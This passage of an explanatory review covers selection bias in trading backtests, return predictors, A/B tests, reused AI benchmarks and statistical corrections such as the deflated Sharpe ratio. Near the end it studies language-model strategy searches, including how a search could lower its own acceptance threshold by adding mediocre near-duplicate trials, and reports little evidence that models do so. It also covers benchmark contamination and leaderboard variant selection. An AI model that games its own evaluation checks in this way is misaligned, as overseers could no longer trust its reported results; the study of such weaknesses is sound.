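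In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) tested this explanation on 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data. With every strategy rescaled to 10% annual volatility, the average return fell from 4.1% in the 12 months before launch to 1.0% in the 12 months after, equivalent to Sharpe ratios of 0.41 and 0.10. Transaction costs can't explain this drop, because the returns exclude them in both periods.

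Liu then sorted the strategies into fifths by how well similar ones had done in the year before launch, compared with their long-run average. Consistent with the explanation, returns after launch rose by about 0.8 points in the lowest fifth and fell by about 3.5 to 4.5 points in the top two.

The regressions support it less well than Liu claims. In the regression Liu calls most informative, the outcome is the change in a strategy's return relative to its peers, and a negative number means a loss. Better conditions before launch have a positive coefficient, so they were associated with a smaller loss, but Liu reads the coefficient as evidence of a larger loss.

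Liu also reports that the regression coefficient on backtested returns fell by 75% when live returns were measured relative to peers. But the original live returns had been rescaled to 10% volatility, while the returns relative to peers had not. For strategies with 5% volatility, that difference alone would halve the coefficient. Market conditions probably explain part of the drop after launch, but these regressions can't show how much.

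### Costs and fees

A backtest can also miscalculate trading costs. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtesting programs, using the same prices and stated costs. With no trading costs, all five programs gave identical results. With costs of 0.6%, the highest level tested, their total returns for strategies that traded heavily differed by up to 3.71 percentage points. In a separate check, they found that one popular program, Backtrader, divided the user's commission rate by 100 by default. Testing on new prices with the same program wouldn't reveal this error.

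InvestmentNews' *Smart-beta funds don’t live up to the backtesting* describes a study of exchange-traded funds that follow fixed rules for choosing shares. The strategies beat the market by an average of 2.77% a year before they were listed as funds, but trailed it by 0.44% a year afterwards, after fees. Fees could explain the whole drop only if they exceeded 3% a year. The researchers, Yang Song, Shiyang Huang and Hong Xiang, blame data mining in the backtests.

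### Published predictors of share returns

Finance journals have published hundreds of return predictors, which are company characteristics that seem to forecast share returns. Researchers typically test a predictor by simulating a portfolio that buys the tenth of shares that score highest on it and bets against the tenth that score lowest.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, used publication dates to separate selection from the effect of traders acting on research. They tracked 97 predictors through three periods:

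- the years covered by the original study
- the years after that data ended but before publication
- the years after publication

Compared with the original data, returns were 26% lower between the end of that data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that earned 10% a year in the original data would then earn 7.4% before publication and 4.2% after it.

Selection luck should not affect returns after the original sample ends, so it should be gone by the second period. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall in that period as an upper limit on the effect of data mining, since some traders may have learned of the results before publication. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to trading on the published findings. This assumes that nothing else reduced returns between the second and third periods, and cheaper trading could have done so. Returns stayed higher for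 portfolios concentrated in shares that are risky or costly to trade, which supports their explanation because other traders would find it harder to remove the profit from those shares.

Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, rebuilt 72 published predictors and kept the 60 with an original Sharpe ratio of at least 0.3. After publication, the ratios were about 43% lower. The year of publication explained 30% of the variation in these declines, and newer predictors fell further. This pattern fits both overfitting and copying by traders, because later researchers may have searched harder for results and traders may have copied newer predictors faster.

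Signs of overfitting explained another 15%. Predictors that took more steps to calculate, or depended heavily on a few observations, lost more. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a predictor added almost nothing. This is compatible with McLean and Pontiff, because if traders cut every predictor's return by about a third, that large effect would explain none of the differences between predictors.

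Researchers discovered these predictors in American data, so Falck and colleagues also tested them in other countries. Sharpe ratios there were about 90% lower, mostly because there were fewer shares, which leaves more risk in the portfolio. After adjusting for this, the drop was 25 to 50%. Some of that may be due to predictors that depend on American accounting rules, rather than to selection luck.

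### How many predictors are real?

Researchers usually judge a predictor by its t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. For a trading strategy, this is the yearly Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. The usual threshold is about 2. Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) proposed 3.0 for new predictors because, according to Yin and colleagues, researchers had already tested hundreds. Liu reports that Jensen, Kelly and Pedersen (2023) examined 153 published predictors across 93 countries and found that most replicated.

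Much of the disagreement comes down to how many of the ideas that researchers try are any good. Suppose the useless ideas have true t-statistics of zero, and the useful ones have true t-statistics spread around zero with a standard deviation of 3. The chance that a measured result is real is then:

| Share of tried ideas that are useful | Measured t-statistic of 2 | Measured t-statistic of 3 |
|---|---|---|
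| 10% | 18% | 67% |
| 50% | 66% | 95% |

Anyone who thinks that researchers test a huge number of bad ideas, and that journals publish the ones that pass by luck, needs a high threshold for accepting a result. But nobody can count the unreported failed tests, so researchers have to infer the share of bad ideas among those tested from the published results.

Chen and Zimmermann (2020) did this in *Publication Bias and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*. They found that returns varied too much between predictors for luck to be the main cause, and that selection accounted for only about 12% of the average return. The t-statistics that Falck and colleagues calculated for their 72 predictors support this conclusion. If every idea were useless, only about one in 17 of the t-statistics above 2 would also be above 3, but half of the 72 were above 3.79. This argument assumes that each published result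 comes from a single test. A researcher who tries many versions of a predictor and reports the best can reach a high t-statistic by luck.

Jensen and colleagues estimate all the predictors together. They shrink each estimated return toward zero, as described earlier, but a predictor gains support if related ones also do well or if it works in several countries. This is reasonable if related predictors reflect the same effect, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if they share a mistake or happened to do well in the same decades.

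The two sides also use "replicate" in different ways. In *Open Source Cross-Sectional Asset Pricing*, Chen and Zimmermann recalculated 161 predictors that had been clearly significant in the original papers, and 98% again had t-statistics above 1.96. This rules out widespread calculation errors but gives little evidence about selection, because a lucky result will reappear when someone repeats the calculation on the same data.

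The average drop on new data also doesn't show how many predictors are real. A drop of 26% could mean that every predictor was overstated by about a quarter, or that a quarter of predictors that looked equally strong were due to chance and the rest were as good as reported.

### Adding up the gains from product tests

Internet companies test a change to a website by showing it to a random share of users. They launch the changes that perform significantly better than the old version, and a team may then add up the measured gains to show what it achieved. In *Winner's Curse*, Lee and Shen of Airbnb (2018) showed that this total is too high on average, even if each experiment is unbiased, because it leaves out the failed tests, whose errors would offset the overestimates for the launched changes.

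Suppose a feature has a true effect a, the noise in its measured effect has a standard deviation σ, and the company launches it if the measured effect exceeds c. On average, testing it adds

σ · φ((c − a)/σ)

to the overstatement of the total, where φ is the standard normal density. If a team tests 100 useless features with σ = 0.5 percentage points and the usual threshold of c = 1.96σ, it will launch two or three of them and claim a total gain of about 2.9 points.

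If the features' true effects instead have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around zero, the team will launch about eight features. The measured gains of those features will total about 10.8 points, twice their true gains of 5.4.

Companies can check the total more cleanly than traders can, by withholding all the launched features from a random group of users and comparing that group with everyone else. Both groups use the site in the same weeks, so seasonal changes affect them equally. The measured difference can still differ from the corrected sum if features interfere with each other or users lose interest in them.

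### New tests for old benchmarks

For most of the 2010s, computer vision researchers measured progress on ImageNet, where a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They had reused the same test images for years, so Recht and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they report that accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images.

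Much of that drop probably came from slightly harder images. If researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most earlier results to learn from. But Mania, Miller and colleagues point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. A retest of MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits, found no overfitting either.

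Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for the same problem in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. During a contest, entrants could see their scores on one part of the hidden test data, but the final ranking used another part. The researchers compared the two sets of scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Recht and several of his colleagues worked on both this study and the ImageNet one, so the two aren't fully independent.

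Mania and colleagues, again including Recht, proposed an explanation. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. The choice of test images affects similar models' scores in much the same way, so a weaker model is less likely to score higher by chance.

The test set was also large enough, at 50,000 images, for a standard bound to guarantee with 95% probability that the measured accuracies of about 257,000 models would all be within 1 percentage point of their true values. Accounting for similarity between the models raises that number about fourfold. Both guarantees require the models to be fixed in advance. If researchers instead choose models based on earlier test results, the proof needs similarity among all the models they might have tried had those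 results been different, and nobody can observe that similarity directly.

Language models' training data may also include the test questions. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the leading models lost little. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions tended to lose more, which suggests that some had been trained on those questions.

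### Testing many variants in private

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by votes. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. New questions arrive all the time, so there is no fixed test set to memorise. But a developer can enter several versions of a model and publish only the best result.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that a few companies had been doing this. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models had received less than 30% between them. In their experiments, training on Arena data improved performance on similar questions by up to 112% in relative terms.

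The Arena's operators disputed the charge of unfairness and said the study contained factual errors. They argued that any developer could test models before release, and that a company that chose to submit more variants wasn't getting special treatment. They also said these tests help developers find the version people like best.

Equal access doesn't remove the winner's curse. If 27 variants are equally good and each rating has an independent standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. This excess disappears from the public ranking if the Arena counts only new votes for the released model. If it also counts the votes used to choose the variant, the excess shrinks gradually as new votes come in.

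New votes don't help if the variants were tuned to please the Arena's voters in ways that other users don't value, because new voters would favor the same traits. They also don't help if the ranked version isn't the one people can use. Meta's first Llama 4 entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the publicly released version later ranked much lower.

Allouah and Duchi see the large sums that depend on language-model rankings as another incentive to game the rankings. Researchers who competed on ImageNet could gain prestige from a high score, but they weren't selling their models to the people who read the ranking.

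### Why benchmarks held up better than backtests

The gap between good and bad candidates, relative to the noise, was much larger on ImageNet. If exactly one of two models is right on 15% of 50,000 images, the difference in their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. Successive generations of models often differed by several points, so chance was very unlikely to change their order.

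Trading rules are much harder to tell apart. A Sharpe ratio estimated from ten years of returns has a standard error of about 0.32. If the candidates' true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.3, the backtest's reliability is about 0.47, and more than half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is luck. Raising the reliability to 0.99 would take about 1,100 years of data, whereas researchers who need more images for a benchmark can collect them.

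ImageNet models were also more alike than the bank strategies. The correlation between two models' errors was about 0.6, based on figures from Mania and colleagues. Liu reports that the average return of similar strategies explained only 7.4% of the day-to-day variation in a typical bank strategy's returns. If all pairs of strategies were equally correlated, the correlation between two of them would be about 0.07, so luck could create much larger differences between their results. However, these are the products that banks chose to sell, and the versions each bank compared before choosing were probably much more alike.

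A trading rule can also stop working because it became known, while a model that recognises dogs will still recognise them after its developers publish the method. ImageNet's retest used images collected to match the old ones, but a live trading record always comes from a different period than the backtest.

A benchmark is much less reliable for picking the best candidate when the leading ones are nearly equal. If two ImageNet models differ by 0.1 percentage points in true accuracy, the better one will score lower on the 50,000 test images more than a quarter of the time.

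## Statistical tests and corrections for a selected winner

Several methods let an analyst judge how much of a winning trading rule's score is luck without waiting for new data. They use the same data that the rule was selected on, and most also need information about the losing candidates.

### White's Reality Check

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) tests whether the best rule in a search beats a benchmark, such as holding the market throughout. It compares the winner's lead with the chance variation in the best result of the whole search, whereas an ordinary test uses the chance variation in one rule's results.

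The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each day and a column for each rule. Each entry is the amount by which the rule beat the benchmark that day. The test then works as follows:

1. Average each column. Call rule k's average f_k, and let V be the largest average.
2. Make an artificial history by drawing days at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. Draw them in runs of consecutive days if one day's results depend on the last, and use the same days for every rule.
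3. Average each column over the artificial history to get f*_k. Subtract f_k from f*_k for every rule and record the largest difference, V*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of V* values that are at least as large as V.

Subtracting f_k makes every rule as good as the benchmark on average, so V* shows how well the luckiest rule would do if none had any skill. All the rules are tested on the same artificial days, so similar rules do well or badly together, and the test accounts for this correlation without needing an estimate of the effective number of trials.

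White applied his Reality Check to forecasts of the S&P 500. He built a model from every combination of three out of 29 indicators based on past prices, 3,654 models in all. Over 758 days, the best one predicted the market's direction correctly 54.7% of the time, against 50.8% for a benchmark based on the average past return. Its p-value was 0.0036 when it was tested as if it were the only model, but 0.204 under the Reality Check, which accounts for the search across all 3,654.

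If the 3,654 models had been independent, at least one would almost certainly have had a p-value of 0.0036 or lower. Searching about 63 independent models would raise a p-value of 0.0036 to 0.204, so White's models must have overlapped heavily. The figure of 63 is rough because he used 500 artificial histories, and 0.0036 corresponds to only about two of them.

Researchers can continue a search without storing the whole table if they keep V and the list of V* values, test each new rule on the same artificial histories, and update the maxima. The p-value drops when a new rule beats all the earlier ones and otherwise rises gradually. It will be too low if researchers leave out failed rules. The test also treats the list of rules as fixed, so it doesn't correct for adaptive reuse.

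### Hansen's refinement

Hansen (2003) showed in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses* that adding bad rules to a search can make the Reality Check miss a good one. The test treats every rule as equal to the benchmark, even one that has steadily lost money. It also compares raw averages, so the rules with the noisiest results determine how high the winner has to score.

Suppose a good rule truly beats the benchmark by 4 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 1 point. The search also included 100 independent rules that trail the benchmark by 20 points, with standard errors of 5 points. The Reality Check treats all 100 as if their true performance equaled the benchmark's. In 5% of artificial histories, the best of them then beats the benchmark by more than 16.4 points, so the good rule has practically no chance of passing.

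Hansen's remedy, published in final form in 2005, makes two changes. It divides each rule's average by its standard error, which in this example lowers the bar to about 3.3 standard errors and gives the good rule a 76% chance of passing. It also stops resetting a rule to zero if the rule falls more than √(2 ln ln n) standard errors below the benchmark, where n is the number of days. This limit, about 1.95 for White's 758 days, eliminates nearly all the bad rules from contention and raises the good rule's chance of passing to about 97%.

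Both tests check only whether the best rule beats the benchmark. A low p-value doesn't show by how much, and the winner's measured lead is still too large on average.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, test the selection procedure instead of a particular rule. They ask how often the rule that wins on half of the record falls in the lower half of the ranking on the rest. The method needs the returns of every rule over the same dates:

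1. Cut the record into an even number S of equal blocks.
2. Choose half the blocks and find the rule with the best Sharpe ratio, or any other measure, on them.
3. Rank that rule against the others on the remaining blocks.
4. Repeat for every way of choosing half the blocks, and report the share of splits in which the winner ranks below the median.

Sixteen blocks give 12,870 splits, but four give six, which is few enough to work through by hand. The table shows the returns of four imaginary rules, in percent, and the measure is total return.

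| Rule | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

| Blocks used to choose | Winner | Blocks used to test | Winner's rank in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Rule 1 | C and D | 4th |
| A and C | Rule 1 | B and D | 3rd |
| A and D | Rule 1 | B and C | 4th |
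| B and C | Rule 2 | A and D | 2nd |
| B and D | Rule 2 | A and C | 2nd |
| C and D | Rule 3 | A and B | 4th |

The winner ranks in the lower half in four of the six splits, so the probability of backtest overfitting is 67%. The figure is high because one very good block often put Rule 1 or Rule 3 ahead when only half the record was available. It is not the probability that Rule 2, the rule chosen on the full record, is bad. Rule 2 made money in every block.

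If all the rules are useless, the rule that wins on one half of the data is as likely to rank below the median on the other half as above it, so the method should estimate a probability of overfitting of about 50%. Bailey and colleagues got 55% when they applied it to 8,800 monthly trading rules on random prices, where the best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. When they added a real monthly pattern to the prices, the best rule's ratio was not much higher, at 1.54, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%. They count this second backtest as valid, although 13% is above the 5% limit they mention as customary for rejecting a model.

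### How accurate the estimate is

To check the method, Bailey and colleagues generated 100 series of 1,000 daily returns. They adjusted 99 of them to have a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over the full record and gave the last a ratio of 0, 1 or 2. The estimated probability of overfitting was close to 100% when the last series had a ratio of 0, 70 to 80% when it had a ratio of 1, and 10 to 20% when it had a ratio of 2. With 2,000 days of returns, the estimate fell to 40 to 50% for a ratio of 1 and to at most 4% for a ratio of 2.

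Over a wider range of settings, the estimates differed from a separate calculation based on extreme value theory by an average of 2.1 percentage points. The largest error was 9.9 points, where the method gave 24.7% instead of 14.8%. Nearly all the errors were overestimates.

But adjusting a series to average exactly zero over the whole record affects these results, because a good first half then guarantees a bad second half. Real returns have no such constraint. If the halves were independent, the winner among 100 useless rules would fall below the median on the other half about 50% of the time, not 100%. If one rule truly had a ratio of 1, the normal approximation gives about 44% for a winner chosen on 500 days and tested on the next 500, not 70 to 80%. The comparison calculation makes the same assumption about the full record, so the small errors don't show that the method predicts performance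 on new data. The example in the documentation of a software package for the method, *Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, uses the same adjustment and gives 100%.

Bailey and colleagues also put the standard error of the estimate below 0.45 percentage points when there are 16 blocks. That figure assumes the thousands of splits are independent, but they all reuse the same 16 blocks. A different stretch of history could give a very different estimate.

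The estimate depends on which rules go into the table. According to Bailey and colleagues, leaving out failed rules makes it too low. Adding hopeless rules can also make it too low, because the winner then beats the median easily. If all the rules are equally good, the estimate will be high even though any of them would be a fine choice. The method also can't detect wrong trading costs or leakage, because these affect every block.

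In a guided search, each result shapes the next attempt. Bailey and colleagues say the table should include only the final rule from each guided search, so a single long search produces only one column, with nothing to rank it against. They also warn against choosing rules to minimise the probability of overfitting, because that probability would then become another score to overfit.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

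The deflated Sharpe ratio, introduced by Bailey and his co-author Marcos López de Prado, needs less information. The analyst must know the winner's returns, the number of trials N, and the variance V of the trials' Sharpe ratios. The threshold, as Gençay (2026) gives it in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, is

SR₀ = √V · [(1 − γ) · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N·e))].

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. The part in square brackets approximates κ, the expected maximum of N normal draws, so SR₀ is the ratio that the best of N useless rules would reach on average. The deflated Sharpe ratio then compares the winner's ratio SR with this threshold:

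DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃·SR + (g₄ − 1)·SR²/4) ).

T is the number of returns, g₃ is their skewness (negative if large losses are more common than large gains), and g₄ is their kurtosis (3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are common). SR and SR₀ must use the same time interval as the returns, so with daily data the analyst divides annual ratios by √252. Users often look for a result above 95%.

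Suppose the trials' annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the winner has a ratio of 1.5 over five years of normally distributed daily returns.

| Trials counted | Threshold (SR₀) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.27 | 70% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 96% |

The same backtest passes or fails depending on whether the analyst counts every trial or only the independent ones. The lower count is plausible, because Gençay found that 100 trials in searches run by language models amounted to only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns.

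Whether to use the lower count depends on how the trials are related. If 100 rules form seven groups of near copies, seven is about right. If the rules are correlated only because they all hold the same market, the count should stay at 100. The shared part moves all their ratios together, so it doesn't add to V. V is already smaller as a result, and reducing the count to seven would allow for the correlation twice.

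V also includes real differences between the rules, so a search that mixes good and bad rules has a higher threshold than luck alone would justify.

The shape of the return distribution matters most when the data are monthly. With seven trials and 60 monthly returns, the winner's deflated Sharpe ratio would be about 91% if its returns had a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, compared with 96% if they were normal.

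### Applying a correction during the search

An automated search can recalculate the threshold after every trial and accept a rule only if it passes. Gençay shows that such a search can lower the threshold for its current best rule by running more trials that score close to the average, because each one reduces the variance V faster than it raises the expected maximum.

In the example with 100 trials and a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner has to exceed a threshold of 1.27. Adding 100 trials that all score exactly the average doubles the number of rules tried, but it lowers the standard deviation to 0.35 and the threshold to about 0.98.

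Gençay proposes setting a minimum value for V in advance, or never letting the threshold fall. Even if the threshold can't fall, someone whose search has already found a good candidate has some reason to add dull trials rather than bold ones, since a bold trial could raise the threshold permanently.

For a stronger guarantee, Gençay points to tests based on e-values, which can be checked after every case without raising the chance of a false alarm. In a simple version, a team comparing a new prompt with the old one starts with a betting capital of 1. On each fresh case where only one prompt is right, the team multiplies the capital by 1.4 if it is the new prompt and by 0.6 if it is the old one. If the prompts are equally good, the multiplier is 1 on average, and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore adopt the new prompt as soon as the capital reaches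 20.

If the new prompt truly wins 70% of these disagreements, the capital takes about 40 of them on average to reach 20. If the prompts disagree on a tenth of all cases, the test needs about 400 cases. A team that plans to test 20 prompts can keep the overall risk at 5% by requiring a capital of 400 for each, which takes about 75 disagreements. The guarantee fails if the team wrote the new prompt after seeing how earlier ones did on the same cases.

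### Estimating what the winner is worth

A team deciding whether a change is worth making needs an estimate of the winner's true value as well as a test. Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey developed a method for this in their 2024 paper "Inference on Winners". The winner was selected because its score was higher than every other score, so the distribution of its score is a normal curve cut off below at the runner-up's score. The method finds the true values that would make the observed score typical of that truncated curve.

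Suppose a winner scores 3, and each score has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary estimate is 3, with a 95% interval from 1.04 to 4.96.

| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.96 to 4.96 |
| 2.5 | 1.93 | −4.5 to 4.8 |

The correction barely changes the winner's estimate when the runner-up is far behind. When the two scores are close, the corrected estimate can fall below the runner-up's score, and the confidence interval becomes almost too wide to be useful. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) note in *Valuing Winners* that the interval can even be infinitely long.

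Andrews and his co-authors therefore also offer a hybrid method. It starts with an interval wide enough to cover the true values of all the candidates at once, and excludes any value for the winner outside it. In the close contest, a 99.5% interval of this kind runs from about 0 to 6, which rules out the absurdly low values. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, the hybrid intervals were more stable than those from resampling methods but wider than necessary.

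### Three different targets

Which correction works best depends on what the estimate is for. Berman and colleagues distinguish three quantities. Suppose option A has a true value of 10 and option B a true value of 9, but B wins the test with a score of 11. The score is 2 points above the true value of the option chosen, and 1 point above the true value of the best option. The team also loses 1 point by choosing B, which is its regret. In general,

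error about the chosen option − error about the best option = regret.

Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two options and 20 to 100 people in total, running each setting 20,000 times. When the options were equally good, cross-fitting had the least bias. This method chooses a winner on half of the data and scores it on the other half, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. When the options differed by 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected score did best. For a difference of 0.2, they recommend cross-fitting to estimate the value of the chosen option and the bootstrap to estimate the value of the best one.

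The bootstrap resamples the data many times, measures how far the resampled winner's score exceeds the original winner's on average, and subtracts that excess from the original winner's score. It corrects too little when two options are truly equal, because their measured scores almost always differ and the resampled data preserve that difference on average. In this case, under normal noise, it removes only about 40% of the bias on average. More data doesn't fix this, because the measured gap and the noise shrink together.

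Modified versions of the bootstrap can handle ties, but their results depend on settings users must choose. Berman and colleagues instead propose a method that checks whether the options are close enough to be tied and sets the width of the confidence interval accordingly. In all their simulations, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. They prove that the coverage approaches the intended rate for any fixed difference between the options as the sample grows, but this doesn't guarantee good coverage for every small difference at a given sample size.

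Their advice is also hard to follow because it depends on how large the true difference is relative to the noise, and the experiment is supposed to measure that difference. With 100 people, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about one standard error. With 100,000 people, the same effect is more than 30 standard errors, and the winner needs no correction.

### Do corrections discard real effects?

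These methods reject good rules along with lucky ones, which is a common objection to them, and the loss can be large. Suppose a search includes one rule with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.5 and 99 independent useless ones, and the analyst has five years of data. The table shows how likely the good rule is to pass different tests, ignoring small corrections to the standard error.

| Test | Ratio needed to pass | Chance that the good rule passes | Years of data for an 80% chance |
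|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test of one rule named in advance | 0.74 | 96% | 2.7 |
| 5% test for the best of 100 | 1.47 | 53% | 7.6 |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio above 95% | 1.87 | 21% | 11.2 |

Allowing for the search nearly triples the amount of data needed. The deflated Sharpe ratio requires even more. With a limit of 95%, the winner must beat SR₀, the average best score of useless rules, by another 1.6 standard errors. If all 100 rules were useless, one would pass in only about 0.15% of searches, rather than 5%. Accepting any rule above SR₀ would be too lenient, for the same reason that a backtest of the minimum length doesn't prove skill.

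When candidates are correlated, the best one needs a smaller lead to pass the test. If White's search was equivalent to about 63 independent tests, the best model needed a lead of about 4.6 points in predicting the market's direction to pass at the 5% level. With 3,654 independent models, it would have needed about 6.2 points. Even with the lower threshold, the test would usually have missed a model with a true lead of 3 points, so White's p-value of 0.204 doesn't show that the winning model was useless.

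A team need not always drop a winner that fails a statistical test. Berman and colleagues find that when a team must pick one of several new designs that cost the same, choosing the one with the highest raw score works well for keeping regret low. A test matters more when the alternative is to keep an existing version, because switching has a cost. In that case, they warn that correcting the bias makes the estimate noisier, which can leave a team unable to tell whether a worthwhile change is an improvement.

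## Language-model trading searches: trials of the corrections and audits of papers

A language model can propose a trading strategy, read its backtest and propose another, so a search that would take a person weeks can finish within hours. Eray Gençay, an independent researcher, built a system in which a search of 100 strategies took 28 to 80 minutes and cost about $2 to $7. Gençay has published two studies that apply the corrections for selection bias to such searches.

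### A leaky strategy that passed the tests

In *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), Gençay deliberately built a strategy that could see the next day's returns. On 453 large American stocks, it had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the years used for design (2017–2021) and 51.5 in the held-out years (2022–2025). Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 100%, and Gençay reports that the strategy also passed the test for the probability of backtest overfitting.

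Both tests check whether luck could explain a result, but this result came from a leak. The leaky strategy earned its simulated returns day after day, so it easily passed the deflated Sharpe ratio's threshold. It also did well in every block of the record, so its rank did not drop in the overfitting test. Testing on held-out years doesn't expose the problem either, because the leak extends to them.

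A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any trader suspicious, but the result of a smaller leak could look like an ordinary discovery. If a leak raised a useless strategy's Sharpe ratio to 1.5 over five years, the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio in a seven-trial search would be 96%, as in the earlier example.

Gençay's remedy is to restrict what the language model can build. The model assembles each strategy from a list of approved features, none of which uses later data, and the system records every backtest so that the trial count is complete.

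### What the restricted searches found

Under these restrictions, GPT-4.1 proposed 100 strategies, of which 99 were usable. The best strategy bet against recent price moves and accounted for trading volume. Its Sharpe ratio in the design years was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the stocks in equal amounts. But the threshold for the 102 recorded trials was 1.21, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 86%, short of the required 95%. In the four held-out years, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, and it returned 4.7% in total, compared with 40.8% for holding the stocks.

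The probability of backtest overfitting was 1% in this search. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the winner could keep its high rank on new data and still earn very little. Across four language-model searches the probabilities were 1%, 11%, 51% and 80%, but all four winners had held-out ratios below 0.2. Gençay nevertheless credits the same test with predicting a failure in a search on 39 exchange-traded funds, where the probability was 80%.

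Gençay also repeated the stock search five times with 18 trials each. All five runs settled on the same family of strategies. The five winning strategies made money in the held-out years, with ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, but none passed the deflated test. Over the same years, holding the stocks gave a ratio of 0.60 and holding an index fund gave 0.67, so it isn't clear that the test rejected anything valuable.

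Four years of data are not enough to decide the question, because over that period a measured ratio has to reach about 1 before its 95% interval excludes zero. In the nine held-out years of the fund data, even a strategy with random weights made 23% and had a ratio of 0.55 (interval −0.06 to 1.18).

### Moving the threshold inside the search

In the other study, Gençay tested the threshold that moves during the search. The search accepted a strategy only if it beat both the previous best and the threshold, and checked it again at the end. The study covers 53 searches by GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, each limited to 100 candidates. Gençay fixed the rules for 47 of them before running any, and later added six exploratory searches that used company accounts.

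Of the 37 searches with a threshold, 36 returned no certifiable discovery. All 16 searches without a threshold returned a strategy, because such a search always has a best candidate. In every group, the 95% interval for each selected strategy's held-out Sharpe ratio included zero. The only strategy that passed the threshold had a held-out ratio of 0.58 (interval −0.29 to 1.54).

The intervals typically extend 0.9 in each direction, so they rule out only large gains. One group of three searches certified nothing, and the strategies they would otherwise have reported had held-out ratios of 0.59 to 0.77. Gençay didn't plant a strategy known to be good, so the study can't show how often the threshold rejects one.

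Gençay's two studies also use different standards. The search accepts any ratio above its threshold, so the strategy with a ratio of 1.69 against a threshold of 1.21 would have passed the final check.

### Why a hundred trials count as about seven

The searches had only 6 to 8 independent streams of returns per 100 trials, largely because the language models kept proposing near-copies. In the typical GPT-4.1 search on stocks, about 62% of candidates had returns that correlated at 0.95 or more with those of an earlier candidate. The estimate of 6 to 8 counts the independent patterns needed to account for the variation in returns. A formula based on the average correlation ρ between pairs of candidates, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), gave 10 to 32, so the effective number of trials depends heavily on how the analyst defines it.

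A threshold based on the full count of strategies is much stricter when many of them are near-copies. The best of 100 independent useless strategies would exceed it about 44% of the time, but the best of seven would exceed it only about 4% of the time. The 36 rejections in 37 searches are therefore roughly what we would expect if none of the strategies had any value.

### How mediocre trials lower the threshold

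Adding near-average trials lowers the threshold because it reduces the standard deviation of the scores proportionally more than it raises the expected maximum, κ. After N trials, one more with an exactly average score lowers the standard deviation by a fraction of about 1/(2N) and raises κ by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N). With 100 trials, the standard deviation falls by 0.50% and κ rises by 0.11%, so the threshold drops by about 0.4%.

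To measure the effect, Gençay replayed 12 recorded searches and inserted 30 mediocre near-duplicates at the 30th trial. The threshold fell by a median of 0.18, and four of the searches then accepted a strategy. A minimum variance, set from earlier searches, limited the median fall to 0.05, and a threshold that can never drop prevented the fall. With either defence, only one search accepted a strategy after the insertion.

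Using the effective number of trials instead of the full count would make the problem worse, because near-copies would then lower both parts of the threshold. Gençay therefore calculates the effective number only after the search.

There is little evidence that language models exploit this weakness on their own. When GPT-4.1 saw a threshold that could fall, 69% of its candidates were near-duplicates, compared with 65% when it saw only the raw results. Each group had only three searches, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

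Both studies come from the same author and search system and use much of the same market data. They don't show how the corrections would perform with another search system, or in a market where good strategies exist.

### Two dozen campaigns with a single-use test

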